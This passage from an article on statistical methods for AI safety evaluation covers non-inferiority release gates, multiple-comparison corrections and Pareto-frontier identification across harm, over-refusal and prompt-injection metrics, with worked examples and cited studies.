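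The no-harm rule also gives developers a reason to test less. In a test of only 40 prompts, a candidate with four harmful responses to A's one would be 7.5 points worse but would still pass, because the standard error would be more than 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a candidate is truly 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10, the candidate passes the no-harm rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

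In the main simulation, a candidate was worse than the incumbent by more than the tolerance on one slice and clearly better on all the others. Each slice had 512 test examples. The simulation counted how often each rule released the candidate.

| Share of trials in which the rule released the harmful candidate | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
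| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority, exact test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-harm rule did worse with more slices because Zhang and colleagues applied the usual correction for multiple comparisons, which makes harm on each slice harder to detect. Under this rule, a candidate whose harm goes undetected is released. The rule would do better than the 99.7% suggests against a much worse candidate. The simulated candidate was 2.2 points worse on the harmful slice, only 0.2 points over the tolerance of 2 points, and almost no test of this size could detect that excess.

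### How developers word the result

*The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of a system that adds curated material to a language model's input, distinguishes a result that demonstrated non-inferiority from one that merely failed to find harm. The study tested whether the added material made answers to unrelated questions worse, on a scale from 0 to 5, with a margin of 0.25 set in advance. With a single model, the interval for the change ran from 0 to +0.13, inside the margin, which demonstrated non-inferiority. In a wider test on five models, the interval for the worst-case subgroup of 40 comparisons ran from −0.63 to +0.05. That interval includes zero, so the study detected no regression, but it also extends far past the margin, so the study reports that it did not establish equivalence.

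OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as generally "on par" with GPT-5.2 Thinking on a set of difficult safety prompts, with statistically significant improvements in two categories. Without a tolerance and an uncertainty interval, a reader can't tell from a phrase like "on par" whether the remaining differences are small or the test was too small to detect them.

Some gates in commercial use deliberately accept more risk than a non-inferiority test would. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. It estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the old version's. By default, a probability of 80% or more blocks the new version, 50% to 80% sends it to a human reviewer, and a lower probability lets it through. Because the method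 starts from a neutral prior, the 50% cut-off is nearly the same as the point-estimate rule. On the harm test, C would have about a 24% probability of being more than 3 points worse than A, so the default settings would let it through. With the company's tolerance of 1.5 points, the probability would be about 64%, which would send C to a human reviewer.

In simulations where the new version was truly worse, the gate still promoted it in 22% to 35% of cases, a modest improvement on the naive gate's 29% to 42%. But a strict non-inferiority test would approve almost nothing, because the firm's test sets contain only tens to a few hundred cases. The gate's handling of missing data and malformed output from an AI judge is worth copying at any threshold, because these can lead to a review or a verdict of "not evaluable" but never to a pass.

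### Why each test can use the full 5%

The company's gate consists of three tests, each with a 5% chance of passing a candidate it shouldn't. Three independent comparisons produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time, but the tests don't need stricter thresholds because the company releases a candidate only if it passes all three.

1. Suppose a candidate is unacceptable. Then at least one of its true rates exceeds A's by more than the tolerance. Choose one such metric, say harm.
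2. The company releases the candidate only if it passes every test, so the candidate has to pass the harm test.
3. A candidate past the tolerance on harm passes the harm test at most 5% of the time.
4. The company therefore releases the candidate at most 5% of the time.

The argument holds for any number of metrics and any correlation between their results. Statisticians call such a gate an intersection-union test. Its p-value is the largest of the separate p-values, which for B are 0.012 on harm, 0.025 on over-refusal and 0.016 on attacks, so B passes with a p-value of 0.025. If the company divided the 5% by three anyway, the threshold would be 0.017, B would fail on over-refusal, and the company would keep A because it had applied a stricter standard than the one it chose.

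The 14% matters when a single success is enough to support a claim, such as "B is better than A on at least one metric". Zhang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical trials with several endpoints draws the same line. (A company could also set the error rate from the costs of its two possible mistakes instead of adopting the conventional 5%.)

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does correct for multiple tests at a gate. This framework for clinical prediction models sets eight criteria that a model must meet before deployment. One, for example, requires that fewer than 5% of patients receive a different decision when a hospital records the same facts in another format. Each of the main criteria gets a 95% confidence interval and one of three verdicts: PASS if the interval is entirely on the acceptable side of the limit, FAIL if it is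 entirely on the wrong side, and INCONCLUSIVE if it straddles the limit. RISED then applies Holm's correction across all eight criteria.

Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that without this correction, a model that meets every criterion would too often receive a FAIL on one of them, which triggers an investigation. The correction does nothing to prevent the release of a bad model. The requirement that the whole interval lie on the acceptable side does that, provided that nobody treats INCONCLUSIVE as a pass. RISED isn't entirely consistent on this point. In its results for a synthetic group of patients, two criteria receive a PASS even though their p-values against the hypothesis that the model exceeds the limit, 0.16 and 0.43, are too high to pass a non-inferiority test.

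The third verdict is still a useful addition to a gate. C's two-sided 95% interval for harm runs from −0.7 to +4.7, which includes the tolerance of 1.5. The company therefore hasn't yet shown whether C is acceptable, and it may want to treat such a candidate differently from one that is plainly worse.

### Why more metrics still make the gate harder to pass

Adding tests leaves the risk of a bad release at 5%, but it gives a good candidate more chances to fail. If the candidate has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes every test in a set of three 73% of the time, and every test in a set of 32 about 3% of the time.

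Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was slightly better than the incumbent on every slice. With 512 examples per slice, the gate released it in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. When they unnecessarily divided the error rate by the number of slices, the release rate fell to 16% with eight slices and zero with 32. Using the same examples for several slices helps, because a lucky or unlucky sample then affects them together. With 32 slices that all used the same examples, the gate released the candidate in 96% of trials. Evaluators can share examples only where one prompt can serve several metrics, and a request that tests for harmful compliance usually can't measure over-refusal.

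More data also helps, and the cost of each extra metric is lower than those percentages suggest. Let γ be the distance between a candidate's true performance and the tolerance, β the accepted chance of wrongly rejecting it, K the number of metrics and W the width of the range in which the difference on a single prompt can fall. By the formula in Zhang and colleagues, a sufficient number of prompts per metric is

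n = W² / (2γ²) × ( √ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β) )².

If α is 5% and β is 20%, going from one metric to 32 raises this number by about three quarters. Halving γ quadruples it. Having one metric on which the candidate is only just acceptable can therefore increase the testing required more than adding dozens of metrics on which it does well.

The company's test has very little power. A candidate with exactly the same true rates as A would pass the harm test 34% of the time, the over-refusal test 30% and the attack test 34%, and would pass all three only about 3% of the time. Even if B's true rates were exactly its measured ones, a repeat of the whole evaluation would approve it only about 31% of the time, so its pass was partly luck. To give a candidate equal to A an 80% chance of passing all three tests, the company would need about 2,500 prompts for the harm test and 1,900 for each of the other two.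 It would need about half as many with paired comparisons and a correlation of 0.5. A tolerance tight enough for very rare harms would require far more.

Zhang and colleagues tried a gate on real data, with one candidate in each of ten runs, and all ten candidates failed because the test had too little statistical power. The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated each digit as a slice with a tolerance of 3 points. The candidates were, on average, slightly more accurate than the incumbents. But each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples, so the statistical test added a margin of about 41 points to every difference. To pass, a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by 38 points on each digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time.

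The margin was so large partly because they used Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any scores within a known range but doesn't account for how little the scores actually vary. Reducing the margin to even 3 points would take about 6,658 examples per digit. On the company's 400 harm prompts, the same inequality would add 12 points, and B would fail too. B passes because the calculation above uses a normal approximation. The approximation seems good enough here, because an interval designed for small counts changes B's upper bounds by less than a tenth of a point. A regulator that insists on a guarantee without approximations would still have to decide how much extra testing that guarantee is worth.

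### Choosing among several candidates

The four-step proof assumes that the company chose one candidate before seeing the test results. Companies often have many candidates, including saved versions from one training run and copies of a model with different safety settings. If a company tests them all and releases any that passes, the chance of a mistake grows quickly with the number tested. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance that at least one of N unacceptable settings passes as 1 − (1 − δ)^N, if the tests are independent and each has error rate δ. For 20 tests at 5%, that is 64%.

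Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all just past the tolerance. Without a correction, the developer released one of them in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were statistically independent, but real versions of one model resemble each other, so in practice the uncorrected error would probably grow more slowly with the number of candidates. The correction is valid whether or not the candidates are independent.

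*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general method for choosing the settings of an already trained model so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit. It returns the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis, while controlling the family-wise error rate across the tests. With probability 1 − δ, every returned setting meets the limit, so the user can pick any of them, even by looking at the same data again. For example, if the company wanted to add a safety filter to B, it could test 20 levels of strictness, keep those that meet its limit on harm, and use the one with the fewest refusals.

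The simplest correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of settings, which wastes power when neighbouring settings behave almost identically. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing had much more power in their experiments. In this method, the user orders the settings before seeing the test data, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It works for a similar reason to the intersection-union argument. To approve any unacceptable setting, the procedure must approve the earliest unacceptable one in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. For the filter, the natural order is from the strictest level to the most lenient. With a bad order, the procedure is still safe, but an early failure can end the search before it reaches the good settings.

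A setting may also have to meet several limits at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues then take the largest of its p-values, as in the intersection-union test, and correct only for the number of settings. They applied this to a system that finds, outlines and names objects in photographs. They set a separate limit on each type of error and chose settings that met all three limits, whereas researchers usually merge the three abilities into one score, called average precision.

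These rules make B's approval less certain than it first appeared. If the company intended to release whichever of B and C passed, it should allow each candidate 2.5%. B's upper bound on over-refusal then rises to +3.01 points, just above the tolerance of 3, and A stays in service. If the company had chosen B as its first candidate based on earlier tests, B could use the full 5% and would pass. If it had put C first, C's failure on harm would have ended the procedure before B was considered.

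Any fixed threshold produces some results that look arbitrary because they depend on a hundredth of a point or on which candidate someone listed first. Zhang and colleagues do not let the developer respond by adjusting the candidate slightly and running it on the same prompts again. In their protocol, the developer searches for candidates on one set of data and certifies the chosen one on another. A repaired model counts as a new attempt and needs new prompts, unless the developer planned for repeated testing from the start.

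### Tolerances across successive releases

A non-inferiority test permits a small deterioration, and several small deteriorations can add up. With a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points, four successive upgrades could take the true harm rate from 3% to 9% even if each was within tolerance of its predecessor. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every candidate with one fixed reference model, or setting a total tolerance for the whole series. The chance of a mistaken release also accumulates, so a developer that wants to limit it to 5% over several upgrades has to divide that 5% among them.

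The EU code seems to prevent this kind of drift. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similar to an earlier model would therefore not qualify as the reference for the next one.

The choice of reference model alone can change the result. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of prompt injections in a test where GPT-5.4 Thinking had resisted 99.8% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 97.1%. With a tolerance of 3 points, GPT-5.5 would fail against GPT-5.4 even on the point estimate, which is 3.5 points lower, but it would be only 0.8 points below GPT-5.2. The commentary also argues that 99.8% is too high for the test to have been realistic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so it evidently did not treat a drop on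 this one test as a reason to keep the older model.

### When a strict gate rejects good models

Even if the chance of releasing any given bad candidate is limited to 5%, more than 5% of released models can be bad. Suppose the company tests 100 candidates, of which ten are as good as B appears to be and ninety are just past one of the tolerances. The gate would pass about three of the ten and perhaps as many as four or five of the ninety.

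In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) designs gates to address this problem. He judges a gate by its precision, the share of approved models that are acceptable, and its sensitivity, the share of acceptable models it approves. His main example has 10 acceptable models and 1,000 unacceptable ones. Each test wrongly passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and wrongly fails an acceptable one 5% of the time.

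If the tests err independently, a gate that requires a model to pass all eight approves 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the acceptable models, which is 6.6 on average. It approves 0.3⁸ of the unacceptable ones, which is 0.07 on average. The precision is 6.6 / (6.6 + 0.07), or 99%. With seven tests it would be 97%.

Real tests often share blind spots, and a flaw that escapes one of them tends to escape others like it. Pollanen represents this with a latent factor, an unobserved quantity θ that each model carries through all its tests:

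score on test j = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × noise on test j.

A model passes a test if its score is above a threshold, which Pollanen sets so that the 30% and 5% error rates hold for every value of ρ. θ measures how easily an unacceptable model's flaw escapes detection across the whole set of tests, or how clearly an acceptable model's quality shows in them. The correlation ρ applies separately within the acceptable and unacceptable groups, so it differs from the correlation between benchmark scores on a leaderboard, which also reflects differences between good and bad models.

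| Correlation ρ | Tests needed for 99% precision | Acceptable models that pass all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, some unacceptable models have a flaw that nearly every test misses, and it takes thousands of tests to catch enough of them. Each added test also gives acceptable models another chance to fail. Pollanen proves that, in this statistical model, adding tests to a pass-all gate brings its precision arbitrarily close to 100%, but also brings the share of acceptable models that pass towards zero.

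An evaluator can instead require only r passes out of k tests. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes already gives 99% precision and keeps practically every good model, whereas requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them. Pollanen recommends the most lenient gate that reaches the target precision. Correlation between tests removes most of the room for leniency. At a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes gives only 86% precision. With 80 tests, only the pass-all gate reaches 99%, and it rejects 72% of the good models. Converting the tests into an effective number of independent ones doesn't solve this, because correlation changes the error rates for good and bad models by different amounts.

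Pollanen also works through a case closer to a developer's routine. A training run has produced 500 checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, of which 10 are acceptable, and the team has 12 tests. If the team assumes a correlation of 0.2, no gate reaches 99% precision. Requiring all 12 passes gives 94% precision and keeps 62% of the good checkpoints, while requiring 11 gives 79% and keeps 86%. If the true correlation is 0.4, the precision of the pass-all gate falls to 62%, and the expected number of bad checkpoints approved rises from 0.4 to 4.3. Being wrong about the correlation, which the team never measured, would therefore lower precision more than relaxing the gate by one test.

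All of these figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on any developer's gate. Measuring the inputs would be difficult because the developer would need many models that it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable by some better standard than the tests. Pollanen also gives a way to certify a gate's precision without the latent-factor model, but in one version of his main example it would require about 221,000 models known to be unacceptable. No developer has nearly that many, so the calculations are mainly useful for seeing how sensitive a planned gate is to correlation.

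The case for leniency also applies only to repeated tests of a single requirement. Pollanen says that an r-of-k rule doesn't permit waiving individually mandatory requirements, which need separate pass-all checks. The company's three metrics are mandatory in this sense, and a two-of-three rule would release C despite its harm rate. If the company had five different tests of harmful responses, it could reasonably accept four passes out of five as its harm requirement, while still requiring B to pass on over-refusal and attacks. But a candidate as safe as A would fail the current harm test about two thirds of the time, compared with the 5% that Pollanen assumes for a good model. The company would do better to buy more prompts before considering a more lenient rule.

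## Keeping every model that no other model beats on all metrics

The release gate requires an incumbent and tolerances that one company sets for itself. A cloud provider that offers dozens of models to thousands of customers has neither. A tutoring service for children may accept many needless refusals to avoid one harmful answer. A hospital's drug-information desk needs answers to questions that sound dangerous, and a firm whose assistant reads outside email worries mostly about prompt injection. On the Pareto view, merging the metrics into one score imposes one customer's priorities on the others, so the evaluator should discard only the models that another model beats on every metric and leave the rest unranked.

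Crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2024) explain in *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* that one option may do very well on one objective and badly on another, while a second is average on all of them, and the results don't determine which is better. Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann (2024) argue in *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* that it would be unethical in a clinical trial to specify how much safety a gain in efficacy is worth.

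Safety tests of language models provide some support for keeping the metrics separate. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Across models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. On OR-Bench, one of the paper's benchmarks, a plain average of the two rates would be similar for Llama-3-8B (5.7%) and Mistral-7B (6.9%), even though nearly all of Llama's failures were needless refusals and nearly all of Mistral's were harmful answers.

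### Strict and ordinary dominance

Ordinary dominance allows ties on some metrics, as long as the dominating model is better on at least one. Strict dominance requires it to be better on every metric. The frontier under strict dominance is therefore at least as large. The two definitions agree on the company's table because no two models have the same measured rate on any metric.

The ordinary and strict definitions give different frontiers when models tie, which happens often in safety tests because harmful responses are rare. Five of the models in the OR-Bench results gave no harmful responses. The ordinary frontier contains only two models: Qwen-2.5-32B, which refused 0.17% of harmless requests and gave no harmful responses, and Mistral-7B, which refused 0.04% but complied with 13.8% of harmful requests. The strict definition removes a model only if another beats it on every metric. No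 model can beat a harm rate of zero, so all five stay, and with Mistral-7B the strict frontier has six members. One of them is Llama-2-7B, which refused 10% of harmless requests and has no measured advantage over Qwen-2.5-32B.

Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) defend the strict rule in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*. They argue that if a user cares only about a metric on which two models tie, performance gives no reason to discard either, and the user can choose between them by price or availability.

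The strict rule is also preferable for a statistical reason, because no finite test can establish that two true rates are exactly equal. Al Hasan and Biswas report the five harm rates as 0.00 ± 0.00 because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures. The widths of their other intervals imply about 650 harmful prompts. A model with a true harm rate of almost 0.5% would produce no failures on that many prompts about one time in twenty. So the five models may not be tied, and Llama-2-7B could be slightly safer than Qwen-2.5-32B.

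### How likely B is to dominate A

B leads A on all three metrics in the example. Suppose the company starts from a flat prior, which treats every true rate as equally likely before the test, and takes the errors on the three metrics to be independent. The probability that B's true rate is lower than A's is then 0.82 for harm, 0.78 for over-refusal and 0.80 for attacks. B dominates A only if all three are true:

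0.82 × 0.78 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51.

When B scores better than A on all three metrics, there is a roughly even chance that it really is better on all three. If the two models were identical, B would still lead on each metric half the time by luck (ignoring exact ties), so it would lead on all three one time in eight.

The same calculation works for every pair.

| Probability that the model in the row dominates the model in the column | A | B | C |
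|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1% | 0.1% |
| B | 51% | – | 2% |
| C | 5% | 0.3% | – |

B and C therefore have probabilities of about 99% and 98% of being on the true frontier. A's probability is between 44% and 49%, depending on how likely it is that B and C both dominate it. Testing the models on the same prompts would make the comparison more precise. If A's and B's results had a correlation of 0.5 on each metric, the probability that B dominates A would rise to 69%.

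Engineers who optimise designs with noisy simulations have used such probabilities for years. *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (2014) reviews methods that estimate them from a fixed number of repeated runs, usually 10 to 30. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (2019) points out that several earlier techniques compare only averages, which doesn't yield these probabilities.

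To discard A with a limited chance of error, an evaluator needs to test whether B dominates it. B must pass on every metric, so this is an intersection-union test, and its p-value is the largest of the p-values for the individual metrics. Those are 0.18 for harm, 0.22 for over-refusal and 0.20 for attacks, so the p-value for dominance is 0.22 and the evaluator keeps A. B passed the release gate on the same data because the gate allowed it to be slightly worse than A, which dominance does not.

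Even if the measured rates were exactly the true ones, a repeat of the whole evaluation would establish B's dominance only about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance, the company would need about 4,700 harm prompts and 4,000 prompts for each of the other metrics. With more models, the evaluator also has many pairs to test. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) deals with a related problem, using three quality criteria and 16 data sets. It first finds which classifiers can be ordered in the sample, then tests which of those orderings are statistically significant.

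### Finding the frontier with as few tests as possible

An evaluator who can choose which model to test next doesn't have to give every model thousands of prompts. Statisticians call the problem of finding the models that no other model beats on all metrics "Pareto set identification." They treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an experimenter repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a noisy result. Auer, Chiang and colleagues (2016) gave the first method for it in *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback* and proved upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed.

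The problem has two versions. With fixed confidence, the evaluator chooses an acceptable error probability, such as 5%, and keeps testing until the chance of misidentifying the frontier is that low. With a fixed budget, the evaluator chooses the number of tests and tries to minimize the error probability. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2024), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, gave the first methods for the fixed-budget version, which they consider more practical for clinical trials because the number of patients is usually limited. A company with a month's testing budget faces a similar limit.

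Both versions rely on a gap that measures how hard each model is to classify. For two models i and j, with lower rates being better, let

m(i, j) = the smallest value, over all metrics, of (rate of i − rate of j).

If m(i, j) is positive, j beats i on every metric by at least that much. A dominated model's gap is its largest m(i, j) over all other models j. On the measured rates, B beats A by 1.0, 2.0 and 2.0 points, so A's gap is 1.0. If A's harm rate fell by one point, B would no longer strictly dominate A, no matter how far behind A remained on the other metrics.

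The gap for a model on the frontier is the smallest separation the evaluator has to confirm, either to show that the model belongs there or to classify another model correctly against it. C's gap is 3.0 points, because B and C each beat the other by a wide margin on some metric. B's gap is only 1.0 point. B is unlikely to be dominated, but the evaluator needs an accurate estimate of B to decide whether A belongs on the frontier.

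Auer and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed grows roughly with the sum of 1/gap² over all models, so halving a model's gap quadruples its contribution. For the company, the sum is 1/1² + 1/1² + 1/3², or about 2.1, and C contributes only a twentieth of it. If the evaluators split their prompts equally, they would use a third of them on C, whose status is already fairly clear.

In each round of the method of Kone and colleagues, the evaluator tests every active model equally often, computes the gaps from all the data so far, and stops testing the model or models with the largest gaps. The evaluator accepts a removed model if it is on the measured frontier at that point and rejects it otherwise. One version removes one model per round, and another removes half of the active models. In the example, the evaluator would stop testing C first and accept it, then use the rest of the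 budget to test A and B.

A and B then have the same gap, and the order of removal matters. If the evaluator accepted and removed B first, A would be the only active model. Nothing would dominate it, so the method would put it on the frontier too. Kone and colleagues therefore break ties by keeping the model that is on the measured frontier, so the evaluator removes A first and rejects it.

Kone and colleagues prove that the probability of returning the wrong frontier falls exponentially as the testing budget grows. But their bound is much too loose for choosing the number of prompts. With the gaps in the example, it reaches 5% only after about 6.6 million tests, each of which measures one model on all three metrics. The bound is more useful for comparing strategies, because they also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

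When the confidence level is fixed in advance, the evaluator also needs a rule for when to stop sampling. The method of Crépon and colleagues finds the smallest change in the true rates that would alter the frontier, and sampling continues until the data rule out even that change. The frontier changes if one of its members comes to dominate another, or if a dominated model stops being dominated. When the required confidence is high, this method needs close to the smallest possible number of samples. But the computing time per step grows as K × p^d, for K models, p of them on the frontier, and d metrics, so with ten models on the frontier, each extra metric multiplies the time by ten.

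The stopping rule of Kone and colleagues, in the posterior-sampling paper, takes less computation. The evaluator draws many sets of possible true rates that are compatible with the data and stops when none of them gives a different frontier. The rule also allows for correlated metrics, such as a drug's toxicity and efficacy. The company is far from stopping under this rule, because almost half of the draws would put A on the frontier.

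### An elimination method for votes

Shan and colleagues adapted elimination in rounds to the pairwise votes that sites such as Arena collect. Their method, Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination (VB-EGE), treats categories of prompts, such as code or mathematics, as separate metrics and assumes that votes within each category follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The evaluator can find the frontier using Borda scores instead of estimating the Bradley-Terry scores. A model's Borda score on a metric is its average probability of beating each of the other models. Borda scores put the models in the same order as the Bradley-Terry scores, so they give the same frontier, and the evaluator can estimate them by counting wins against random opponents. For K models, d metrics and an error probability δ, the method works as follows.

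1. All models start as active, and the list of accepted models is empty.
2. In phase m, each active model meets random opponents on each metric until it has n = 2 × 4^m × ln(4Kdm²/δ) results. The opponents come from the full list, including models that have already left, so that the meaning of the Borda score never changes.
3. The evaluator takes each model's share of wins as its estimated Borda score and computes the frontier and the gaps among the active models.
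4. If the largest gap is greater than 2 × 2^−m, that model leaves. The evaluator accepts it if it is on the measured frontier and rejects it otherwise, giving priority to rejections when gaps tie. The evaluator then recomputes the gaps from the same data and repeats this step until no gap is large enough.
5. The next phase begins, with about four times as many results per model and half the threshold. When only one active model remains, the evaluator accepts it and stops.

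If every gap is greater than zero, VB-EGE returns exactly the strict frontier with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of comparisons it needs grows with d times the sum of 1/gap². Shan and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose one model strictly dominates all the others. Raising any other model's score far enough on a single metric would put that model on the frontier, so a reliable method has to rule out d(K − 1) separate possibilities.

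VB-EGE was tested on recorded votes from three Arena data sets, and the frontier in the full record was treated as the truth. The three baseline methods all spread their comparisons evenly, and one of them was VB-EGE without elimination.

| Data | Models | Metrics | On the frontier | Vote records | Comparisons, VB-EGE | Comparisons without elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 3 | 73,135 | 87 million | 1,436 million |
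| Search Arena | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4,305 | 124 million | 493 million |
| Vision Arena | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23,458 | 9 million | 40 million |

Every method found the right frontier in all 100 trials on each data set. The three alternatives needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many comparisons as VB-EGE. The lowest ratio was on Search Arena, for a method that fits Bradley-Terry scores to evenly sampled pairs.

VB-EGE does save comparisons, but the totals are still very large. Shan and colleagues reached them by drawing the same records repeatedly, about 29,000 times each on Search Arena. Even on Vision Arena, where VB-EGE needed the fewest comparisons, it drew each record about 375 times on average. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently VB-EGE recovers the frontier of a fixed set of records, but not whether 4,305 records were enough to identify the models that users would prefer in the long run.

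The frontier also depended on how votes that named no winner were counted. The main analysis drops ties and "both bad" votes, which made up 28% to 38% of the records. Counting each of them as half a win for both models added MiniMax-M1 to the Arena frontier. Another treatment, based on a fitted model of ties, also added MiniMax-M1 but removed a version of ChatGPT-4o. On Vision Arena the frontier stayed the same, but the smallest gap shrank and the number of comparisons needed rose from 9 million to 115 million or 472 million, depending on the treatment. For safety, treating "both bad" as a tie seems wrong, because both models have failed if both answers are harmful.

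### How fast the frontier grows with more metrics

The main objection to the Pareto view is that with enough metrics it excludes almost no models. A model is kept if it beats each rival on at least one metric, and every added metric gives it another chance to do so.

The expected size of the frontier is easy to calculate if the metrics are independent and there are no ties. With two metrics, list the models from best to worst on the first. The k-th model in the list is on the frontier only if it is the best of the first k on the second metric, which has a probability of 1/k. For ten models, the expected number on the frontier is

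1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9.

With three metrics, the k-th model is kept only if it is on the two-metric frontier of the first k. By the same reasoning, the expected number kept is 5.1 of the ten.

| Independent metrics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frontier, ten models | 1 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that, for a large number n of models, there is a threshold at about 2 × log₂(n) independent metrics. Many models are dominated, meaning another model beats them on every metric, when the number of metrics is well below the threshold, but almost certainly none are when it is well above. This is because one model beats another on all d metrics with probability 1/2^d, while the number of pairs grows only as n². The threshold is about 7 metrics for ten models and 13 for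 a hundred, and a long system card can easily report more than 13 safety scores.

Real metrics are rarely independent, and the frontiers that Shan and colleagues found are much smaller than this calculation predicts. If the metrics were independent, the expected frontier would contain 21.5 of the 35 models on Arena, 7.9 of 8 on Search Arena and 11.6 of 12 on Vision Arena, but the observed frontiers contained 3, 5 and 3. A model whose answers people prefer on code tends to do well on mathematics too. Such correlations help narrow the choice on general quality, but the near-zero correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance suggests that safety metrics may narrow it less.

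Sampling error makes the problem worse, because an evaluator who discards only the models shown to be dominated will keep some that are dominated but haven't been shown to be. In the example, the company keeps all three models.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, raise a separate objection to publishing frontiers. Developers who adjust each submission after seeing earlier results can gradually fit their models to the test prompts, even if the prompts stay hidden. A leaderboard with one score reveals something about the test only when a model sets a new record, but on a frontier with many metrics, a large share of submissions are undominated, and each of these reveals more.

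The main theorem gives the number of prompts needed to report the best score reliably, under any weighting a user might ask for, after k such submissions. If the number of metrics is fixed, the number of prompts grows with log k. Once the number of metrics is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of prompts grows with √k, which is much faster.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten metrics. Each submission was a random rule for sending prompts to one of two language models. They used the published feedback to combine these rules by majority vote into a final entry. That entry ranked first on the reused prompts but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials when the benchmark published undominated results, and in 49% when it published only new records of an average score. The attacks were designed to exploit the feedback and used thousands of submissions,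 so ordinary development may do far less damage. The risk is small for a company that tests three models on private prompts, but a regulator that publishes a frontier for years should plan to replace the prompts.

### Minimum standards, tolerances and narrower weights

Defenders of the Pareto view can shrink the frontier without fixing a single set of weights. The simplest way is to require a minimum standard on each metric before comparing models. Without one, Mistral-7B stays on the OR-Bench frontier despite complying with 13.8% of harmful requests, because its refusal rate on harmless requests is 0.13 percentage points lower than Qwen-2.5-32B's. Capping harmful compliance at 5% removes Mistral-7B and leaves Qwen-2.5-32B alone on the ordinary frontier.

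In *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025) look for the frontier only among options that meet such limits. In the version they focus on, the evaluator must also give a reason for rejecting each option, either that it breaks a limit or that an option within the limits dominates it. If both are true, the evaluator can give either reason.

They show that checking the limits first and then finding the frontier of the remaining models can waste arbitrarily many prompts. If a model's true harm rate is almost exactly at the limit, deciding which side it is on could take millions of prompts, although a few hundred might show that another acceptable model beats it on every metric. Their method works on both questions at once and rejects a model for whichever reason it can establish first.

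A limit on the harm rate can narrow the company's choice more than the dominance test did. If the rate must be below 4%, B's eight harmful responses in 400 are few enough to show that it complies (p = 0.02). A's twelve are not (p = 0.19), and C's measured rate is already over the limit. A company that requires statistical evidence of compliance would therefore keep only B. However, correcting for testing all three models would lower the significance threshold to 0.017, and B would just miss it.

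The same methods can choose the instructions given to a model instead of the model. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, considered a developer with many candidate prompts and a fixed number of test runs. One of their algorithms looks for the prompt that does best on a main metric while meeting a limit on another. After each round, it takes the prompts that appear to meet the limit and ranks them by the main metric. It places the others below them, ordered by how close they come to meeting the limit, and drops the prompts at the bottom of the list. It also uses each prompt's results to estimate how similar prompts would do.

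This algorithm achieved over 80% of the best possible score within the limit on one news-summarisation task and over 90% on another, compared with 20% to 50% for simpler methods. A second algorithm, which looks for the whole frontier, also beat its rivals, but by a smaller margin. The plotted example measures brevity and overlap with a reference summary, so the results don't establish how well the algorithms would work with rare harmful responses. The theory suggests that if the best prompt only narrowly meets the limit, finding it takes many tests, however bad the alternatives are. A company that wrote 50 system prompts for B to reduce its over-refusal could easily face this problem, because the most permissive acceptable prompt will often be close to the limit on harm.

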